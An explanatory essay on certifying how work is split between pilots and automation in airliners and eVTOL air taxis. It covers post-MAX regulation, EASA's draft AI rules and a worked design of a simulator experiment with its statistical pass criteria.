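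The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a rule that took effect in September 2024, mainly concerns hidden failures and consistency between systems. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, all made before the MAX accidents. In the accompanying guidance, which covers pilots more fully, the FAA calls for clear records of how long they take to respond to failures and asks manufacturers to consider how complex the crew's task is and how many failures they face. This improves on the assumptions behind MCAS, but manufacturers may propose another way to comply.

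Progress on alerts has been slow. Five years after the NTSB asked for standards, a subcommittee advising the FAA (2024) was still urging the agency to begin the research "as soon as possible". The subcommittee expected the work to take several years.

### How regulators approve eVTOL aircraft

Winged eVTOL aircraft do not fully fit the existing rules for either aeroplanes or helicopters. The FAA treats them as a "special class" and combines existing requirements with new ones for each design. In 2024 it published final criteria for the first Joby and Archer aircraft and issued a rule for their pilots. Although these aircraft are easier to handle, their pilots still need a qualification for the specific type and, to carry paying passengers, a commercial licence.

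EASA has used its own special condition since 2019. It puts aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas in the "Enhanced" category and requires them to be able to continue to a safe landing after a failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to these aircraft, so a four-seat air taxi would have to meet the same target as an airliner.

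That target affects each function differently. If the computers that stabilise the aircraft all fail near the ground, the pilot probably cannot help, so the computers have to meet the target by themselves. If another aircraft blocks the landing pad, the manufacturer may be able to rely on the pilot to go around, provided it can show that the pilot will notice in time.

Airliner manufacturers can base some of these predictions on decades of experience, but eVTOL manufacturers have little to draw on. Neogi and colleagues expect them to need new experiments, and give NASA's simulator studies as an example. Those studies are a useful start, but the evaluators knew to expect traffic, so the results are weak evidence of what an air taxi pilot would do on an ordinary working day.

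### Europe's draft rules for AI

Under conventional approval methods, engineers specify in detail what a system should do, then check that the design does it. This is harder with machine learning because a system's behaviour depends on its training data. An air taxi's camera system might detect a blocked landing pad in every test but miss one in unusual light, even if its code has no errors.

EASA proposed its first rules for AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Ryan, the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers EASA's Levels 1 and 2, where systems assist people or cooperate with them, but not Level 3, where the machine may act with little or no human intervention in real time.

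The public comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had still not published its responses. The proposal is the first of two, and the second will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to publish the second in 2026. EASA's June 2026 guidance paper does address Level 3, but it too was a draft for comment.

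In its paper for the September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. It also wants the amount of evidence to increase with how much people rely on the system. A tool that people rely on without checking needs more evidence than one whose output somebody checks fully and independently, which may need no separate approval. This is sensible if the person actually does the check well, but the MAX accidents show how easily a manufacturer can overestimate what a person will catch.

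### No agreed way to check the pilot's response

Manufacturers test how crews respond to failures, but each follows its own internal process. Neogi and colleagues found no established industry document that describes how to validate an assumed crew response or how much justification is enough. Two companies could therefore make the same assumption about a pilot and support it with very different evidence.

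After the MAX accidents, regulators asked SAE, an engineering standards body, to connect human-factors work with safety assessment, and an SAE subcommittee began drafting reports. The page for an equivalent European group, EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2*, lists a draft report on human considerations in functional hazard assessments, with a target date of 30 June 2026. FlightGlobal reports that EASA has proposed its own method for large aeroplanes, which covers how crews recognise and diagnose a failure.

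GAMA has published a method for predicting crew errors (December 2024) and a guide to choosing representative pilots for tests (December 2025). Using representative pilots makes a test more realistic, but the manufacturer still has to decide how to surprise them and how many must respond correctly.

The NTSB and the international panel wanted the FAA to develop the method, but GAMA argues that industry should, because the FAA's policy is to approve a manufacturer's data and not its analytical technique. Manufacturers know their own systems best, which supports GAMA's position. But they also have an interest in methods that are cheap to apply, and the four-second assumption shows the risk when they adapt guidance to a purpose it was not written for. An industry standard would need independent scrutiny to be convincing.

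The rules assume that an aircraft is its pilot's tool, which leaves a further gap that matters most when one person supervises several aircraft. Suppose a navigation fault on one air taxi significantly increases its remote supervisor's workload. That fault would be classed as "major". If a storm is already delaying two other aircraft, the same fault may leave the supervisor too overloaded to be relied on. It would then be "hazardous", and the maximum allowed failure rate would be 100 times lower. An assessment that considers one aircraft at a time would miss this difference.

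### Reasons for moving in stages

A hazard assessment covers only the failures someone has thought of, so regulators have a good reason to keep a pilot on board while they gain experience. Neogi and colleagues expect eVTOL aircraft to rely on people to handle unexpected problems for the foreseeable future, because researchers have too little data on how pilots solve them to design a machine that could solve them too. EASA expects early uses of AI to be incremental, and plans to try new airliner technology with two working pilots before it considers smaller crews.

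The rules give manufacturers a reason to start with a pilot on board. Manufacturers can then rely on the pilot to respond to some failures, which lowers how reliable the equipment must be, and they can use more of the existing requirements. New requirements take time to negotiate, and companies that sell abroad may have to satisfy more than one regulator. When the FAA proposed its 2024 rule, almost all the organisations that commented asked it to match Europe's requirements more closely. Wisk has nevertheless chosen to start with an air taxi that has no pilot on board, so it avoids designing a cockpit but has more to prove at the start.

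Moving in stages also carries a risk, because a small change to the equipment can greatly change the pilot's job. The MAX was a modified version of an earlier aircraft. GAMA recommends that the FAA consider changes in the crew's responsibilities, procedures and training when it decides how thoroughly to review a modified design. Suppose a manufacturer wins approval for a piloted air taxi and later updates the software so that cameras, rather than the pilot, watch the landing pad. The aircraft might look and fly as before, but the manufacturer could no longer rely on the pilot to notice a blocked pad and would need new evidence that the cameras will detect one.

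## How to design a test that could show an allocation is safe

Suppose a company has built a four-seat winged air taxi with one pilot on board, and it wants approval for the automation to fly the landing. The automation slows the aircraft from 70 knots to a hover and sets it down on the pad. The pilot watches for hazards such as other aircraft, checks that the automation is working, and can start a go-around with one button. The company and its numbers are invented, but a real manufacturer would face the same problems.

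### Two hypotheses

Another aircraft may taxi onto the pad during the approach whether the pilot is supervising the automation or landing by hand, so the company can compare how the two groups handle it. The automation may also stop slowing the aircraft halfway through the approach. Pilots landing by hand cannot encounter that fault, so the company needs an absolute limit instead of a comparison. A NASA presentation, *Enabling novel collaborative control paradigms for HMT in eVTOL* (2025), includes recovery from both expected and unexpected failures among the things a designer has to consider.

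The company's hypotheses are:

- **Blocked pad:** pilots supervising the automation avoid the other aircraft nearly as often as pilots landing by hand, with a success rate less than 10 percentage points lower.
- **Failed automation:** when the automation stops slowing the aircraft and no alarm sounds, more than nine pilots in ten still go around or land safely.

The company fixes these hypotheses, along with every measure and pass limit, before the first pilot arrives. Otherwise it could search through dozens of measures afterwards and report only the ones with good results.

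Both groups of pilots use the same displays, so that the effects of display and automation can't be confused, as in NASA's eVTOL study. The display alone could affect how pilots perform. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled earlier experiments and found that pilots were worse at detecting off-nominal events when they had advanced equipment such as head-up displays or graphical route displays.

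### One surprise per pilot

If researchers announce the fault, they measure only how well a pilot can recover from it. In service, the pilot also has to notice that something is wrong, and many do not. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined 35 studies from realistic flight simulators. Some events were truly surprising, such as a blocked runway on the last landing of an otherwise uneventful series. Others were merely unexpected, because a different system had failed earlier in the session.

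| Event outside the cockpit | Share that pilots missed |
|---|---|
| Truly surprising | 50% |
| Merely unexpected | 23% |

Pilots seem to become more alert after one failure, even of something unrelated. The two figures come from different studies with different pilots, so some of the gap may have other causes. But if a company staged ten failures for each pilot, most of its data would come from pilots who expected another failure, and it might report half the true miss rate.

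Pilots can still be surprised after some practice. In the stall experiment by Landman and colleagues, the order of the surprise and the announced stall made no significant difference. The researchers had asked the pilots beforehand about their experience of disorientation to make a cover story about motion illusions convincing. After the first surprise, though, a pilot knows that the researchers stage them, so the company counts only that one.

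The test also needs a cover story, which an ethics committee has to approve. The researchers tell the pilots that the study is about flying quiet approaches in gusty wind, and explain the deception afterwards.

Pilots expect trouble in a simulator because that is usually why they are there. In *Technical Challenges of Upset Recovery Training*, Bürki-Cohen calls this the "simulator mindset" and suggests ways to weaken it. She recommends that the pilot wear a headset and harness, hear radio calls to other aircraft, and be interrupted at inconvenient moments. She also advises against freezing the simulation, opening the door or bringing in snacks. Bürki-Cohen was writing about training, but the advice suits a test even better, because a pilot who is only half immersed will look more alert than the same pilot at work.

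### The programme

Before testing pilots with unexpected faults, the company has test pilots fly each fault with full warning. Horn and colleagues tested reversions to a simpler control mode in a similar way. If a forewarned test pilot cannot save the aircraft, the company has to redesign it, and testing the fault on anyone else is pointless.

The main experiment has four groups.

| Group | Who flies the landing | What happens on the last landing | Pilots |
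|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown | Pilot, through the stabilising computer | An aircraft taxis onto the pad | 150 |
| Supervised | Automation | An aircraft taxis onto the pad | 150 |
| Silent fault | Automation | The automation stops slowing the aircraft, with no alarm | 61 |
| Forewarned | Automation | An aircraft taxis onto the pad, and the pilot knows it will | 40 |

**Pilots.** The company recruits people who could plausibly fly air taxis for a living, some from aeroplanes and some from helicopters, and randomly assigns the pilots from each background to groups. It excludes professional evaluators, whom NASA used, because they are unusually good at finding faults. Like Landman and colleagues, it also excludes simulator instructors and anyone who has been in a similar experiment.

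**Training.** Every pilot in the test completes the course that the company plans to give its working pilots and must pass the same check at the end. Unlike NASA, the company does not let pilots repeat a run after moving a control the wrong way out of habit, because they could not repeat a real flight with passengers aboard.

**Scenarios.** Each pilot flies 30 landings over two days, in calm air and in wind from several directions. Other aircraft appear on most approaches and stay out of the way, so seeing one doesn't warn the pilot that the event is coming. The event comes on landing 30. A working pilot might fly hundreds of landings between faults, far more than the 29 uneventful ones here, so pilots in service may well be less alert than those in the test.

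**Measures.** Computers record when the pilot first looks at the hazard, when the pilot first acts, and how close the aircraft comes to the obstacle. A program applies the scoring rules, so no researcher has to judge whether a late go-around was good enough. Afterwards, pilots say what they thought was happening and whether they had expected anything. The main analysis includes pilots who had expected something, because excluding them after seeing their scores could bias the result. A separate analysis leaves them out.

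| Result | Pass limit |
|---|---|
| Stayed 100 feet clear of the other aircraft, supervised compared with hand-flown | Less than 10 percentage points worse, after allowing for chance |
| Stayed 100 feet clear, supervised group alone | More than 80%, after allowing for chance |
| Went around or landed safely after the silent fault | No more than 2 failures in 61 |
| Routine landings | Within 10 feet of the target, NASA's "adequate" limit |
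| Workload and preference | None; the company reports them |

The second row covers the possibility that landing by hand is itself unsafe. If pilots flying by hand hit the obstacle half the time, an allocation could match their performance and still be unsafe.

Recruiting about 400 pilots would be hard, since the European project on smaller airline crews took ten months to find five crews. A company might do better to add the surprise to the simulator sessions its pilots already attend, although pilots are more careful than usual in those sessions and would soon tell one another about the surprise. If it can recruit only 40 pilots, it should still run the test but claim much less.

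### Why good landings are not enough

Routine landings are far easier to collect than surprise failures. Feary and colleagues planned about 45 approaches for each of 11 pilots, or roughly 500 in all. Those approaches provide a good deal of evidence about how well automation slows an aircraft, but almost none about what a pilot does when the automation stops, because it kept working. The sample size for that question is the number of pilots who faced a surprise failure, which is zero in 500 normal landings.

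Workload ratings have the same weakness. A pilot may report a low workload because the automation is doing the job well, or because the pilot has stopped checking it. Paul and colleagues found that the share of missed strikes in simulated combat missions fell from 33 per cent without help to 8 per cent with the most automation, and workload also fell. These findings apply to missions on which the automation works. Pilots can also prefer a less safe option. Nearly all NASA's pilots liked the most automatic option best, yet Monk and colleagues concluded that the extra attention to cockpit displays made pilots more likely to lose separation from traffic.

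The company therefore uses routine results only to reject automation modes, such as one that lands badly on a calm day. A mode that lands well still has to go through the surprise test.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose 11 pilots face the silent fault and all of them recover. If the true chance of a miss is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

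with *n* = 11. A miss rate of 10 per cent would still produce a perfect score 31 per cent of the time, so 11 successes hardly rule it out. The usual convention is to rule out only those miss rates that would give a perfect score less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest rate that survives is the 95 per cent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the short version for samples of more than 30 to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the exact bound is easy to compute for small samples.

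| Pilots, all successful | Exact upper bound on the miss rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24% | 27% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

So after 11 perfect recoveries, nearly one pilot in four might still miss the fault.

Suppose, as with the runaway trim motor, that the fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and pilots may miss at most one in 10,000. Showing that directly would take about 30,000 trials without a miss, and as many pilots if each is surprised only once. A single miss would raise the number to about 47,000. Pilots who missed exactly one fault in 10,000 would pass the 30,000-trial test only 5 per cent of the time, so the company would need pilots much better than the target to have a fair chance of passing.

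Earlier evidence could shorten the test. If the regulator accepted it as equivalent to 29,000 flawless trials, another 1,000 would be enough. But almost the whole case would then depend on the judgement that the earlier evidence applies to the new aircraft.

A more promising way out is to ask less of the pilot. The company adds an independent monitor, a separate computer that compares the aircraft's actual slowing with the plan and starts a go-around if they differ. The rate of catastrophes is then

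fault rate × share the monitor misses × share of those that the pilot also misses.

If the monitor misses one fault in 1,000 and the pilot misses one in ten of those, the result is 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in a billion, which is the regulators' limit. Engineers can test the monitor many thousands of times, because a computer doesn't learn to expect the next fault. If 29 pilots are tested and all of them catch the fault, that is enough to show that the pilot's miss rate is below 10 per cent. The company tests 61 because that allows two misses with the same confidence, and a test that allowed none would reject many acceptable designs.

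This calculation multiplies the pilot's miss rate by the monitor's, which is correct only if the pilot does as well on faults the monitor misses as on those it catches. A single false speed reading could both cause the monitor to miss a fault and appear on the pilot's display. The silent-fault group therefore faces a fault that the monitor has missed.

The pilots may well fail to catch this fault. If the automation stops slowing the aircraft halfway through the deceleration, they have about seven seconds before it reaches the pad, and in the pooled simulator studies half of the truly surprising outside events went unnoticed. If pilots also missed half of these faults, the monitor could miss at most one in 5,000. With no pilot at all, it could miss at most one in 10,000, so relying on the pilot would only double the monitor's allowable miss rate for this fault.

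### "No significant difference" is not equal safety

The blocked-pad comparison needs a different calculation. Suppose 18 of 20 pilots avoid the other aircraft when landing by hand, and 15 of 20 do when supervising. The difference is not statistically significant, but the experiment is too small to show that the two ways of landing are equally safe. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 38 percentage points worse with automation to 8 points better.

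Medical researchers face this problem when they want to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. They use a non-inferiority test, and the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), still a draft, explains how. Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the right side of that margin. For the air taxi, with a margin of 10 points, the rule is

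lower end of the interval for (supervised success rate − hand-flown success rate) > −10 points.

The three invented results below show how this verdict can differ from the one on significance.

| Pilots in each group | Hand-flown success | Supervised success | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Significantly different? | Passes the 10-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 75% | −38 to +8 | No | No |
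| 200 | 90% | 89% | −7 to +5 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 90% | 87% | −5 to −1 | Yes, worse | Yes |

In the last row, automation makes pilots measurably worse at avoiding the obstacle and still passes. Whether that is acceptable depends entirely on the margin, so the company has to defend it in terms of accidents:

extra missed conflicts per landing = how often a pad is blocked × margin.

If a pad were blocked once in 10,000 landings, a margin of 10 points would allow one extra missed conflict in 100,000 landings, which is far too many. If ground staff kept the pads clear enough that one was blocked only once in 10 million landings, the same margin would allow one in 100 million. The company can choose this margin only if it also controls the pads.

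A smaller margin requires larger groups. If pilots succeed 90 per cent of the time under either allocation, the company would need about 140 pilots in each group for an 80 per cent chance of passing with a margin of 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, it would need about 565 in each group.

A careless experiment makes this test easier to pass, which is the result the company wants. In an ordinary test for a difference, carelessness tends to hide the effect the researchers hope to find. If every pilot expected the obstacle, for example, both groups would avoid it, the difference between them would be close to zero, and the automation would look fine. The European Medicines Agency calls the ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity", and warns that without it two treatments seem more alike than they are.

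Where ethics allow, drug researchers can guard against this by giving a third group a placebo, to check that the trial can distinguish a working drug from an inactive one. The forewarned group serves a similar purpose, because its pilots should react clearly faster than the surprised ones. If they do not, the surprise probably failed, and the company cannot use the comparison even if the results look good.

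### From models to service

The simulator experiment can include only two surprise events, so the company has to choose them carefully. Hazard analysis lists the dangerous situations, and a model of attention can help rank them. Wickens and colleagues' model simulates a pilot's gaze shifting around the cockpit twice a second, and counts an event as missed if the gaze has not reached it within 7.5 seconds. The model predicted that a pilot using a traffic display to keep clear of other aircraft would miss 62 per cent of surprising events outside, and 83 per cent if also dealing with an engine failure.

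Those predictions are rough. Across six conditions from the pooled studies, the model's miss rates were within 15 percentage points of the real ones, but the researchers were fitting the model to existing results. The tools in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* also model people coping worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more. Models like these are good enough to show where on the pad an obstacle would be hardest to notice. The company puts the obstacle there and measures how often real pilots miss it.

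Flight tests then check whether the simulator was realistic. Taxiing an aircraft into the path of an unsuspecting pilot would be too dangerous, so the company can have pilots fly the approach to an imaginary pad 2,000 feet up, with a safety pilot beside them, and make the automation stop slowing the aircraft. It records how often the pilots look outside and how quickly they respond, and compares both with the simulator results. This works best if the company measures the same things throughout. The metrics in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* suit this because researchers can take them from models, simulators and real operations. If pilots take over a second longer to respond in the air than in the simulator, the company corrects the simulator and repeats the experiment.

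Passenger service comes last, and it cannot confirm the final target either. A fleet of 100 air taxis, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would have to fly for 15,000 years without a catastrophe to show a rate below one in a billion hours. But passenger service could check one part of the calculation much sooner. If the fleet flew 300,000 hours, which would take 18 months, without the automation once failing to keep slowing an aircraft, the company would have good evidence that this fault occurs less than once in 100,000 hours.

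Flights in service can also reveal hazards missing from the list. The company records every go-around, every action by the monitor and every pilot takeover. It also has people watch video of randomly chosen landings with no reported problems, because pilots can't report an obstacle they never saw.

### Moving forward and moving back

The company and the regulator agree in advance what would justify each step, and what would reverse it.

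| Stage | Move on when | Stop or move back when |
|---|---|---|
| Models and hazard analysis | Every dangerous combination found has a design fix or a test scenario | A later stage reveals a hazard that was not on the list |
| Simulator | Every pass limit is met, and the forewarned pilots were faster | The company changes a display, an alarm or software in a way that alters what the pilot has to notice |
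| Flight test with a safety pilot | Pilots look and respond much as they did in the simulator | They respond more than a second later |
| Limited service, in daylight and good visibility, at staffed pads | 300,000 hours pass without the slowing fault, and no pilot misses a blocked pad | The fault is more common than claimed, or a pilot misses a blocked pad |
| Wider service | The same records stay good in each new kind of weather and at each new kind of pad | As in limited service |

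The triggers for returning work to the pilots are all events less serious than an accident, because they are meant to prevent one. For the slowing fault, the company can calculate a trigger. If the true rate is one in 100,000 hours, the first 50,000 hours should produce an average of 0.5 faults. The chance of two or more is then about 9 per cent, which is low enough to justify an investigation. The chance of three or more is only 1.4 per cent, so after a third fault the company returns the landing to the pilots while it looks for the cause.

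Such a rule is much easier to agree on before the aircraft carry passengers. After that, every step back costs money, and people will always find a reason to think the third fault was a special case. Somebody outside the company should therefore hold the data and apply the rule.

The company also has to be able to return landings to the pilots. If the automation has been landing for 18 months, some pilots may no longer land well by hand, and giving the job back to them could be more dangerous than the fault. The company therefore has to keep them in practice throughout, with regular hand-flown landings in the simulator or on flights without passengers. Otherwise, the only safe response to a fault is to stop flying.
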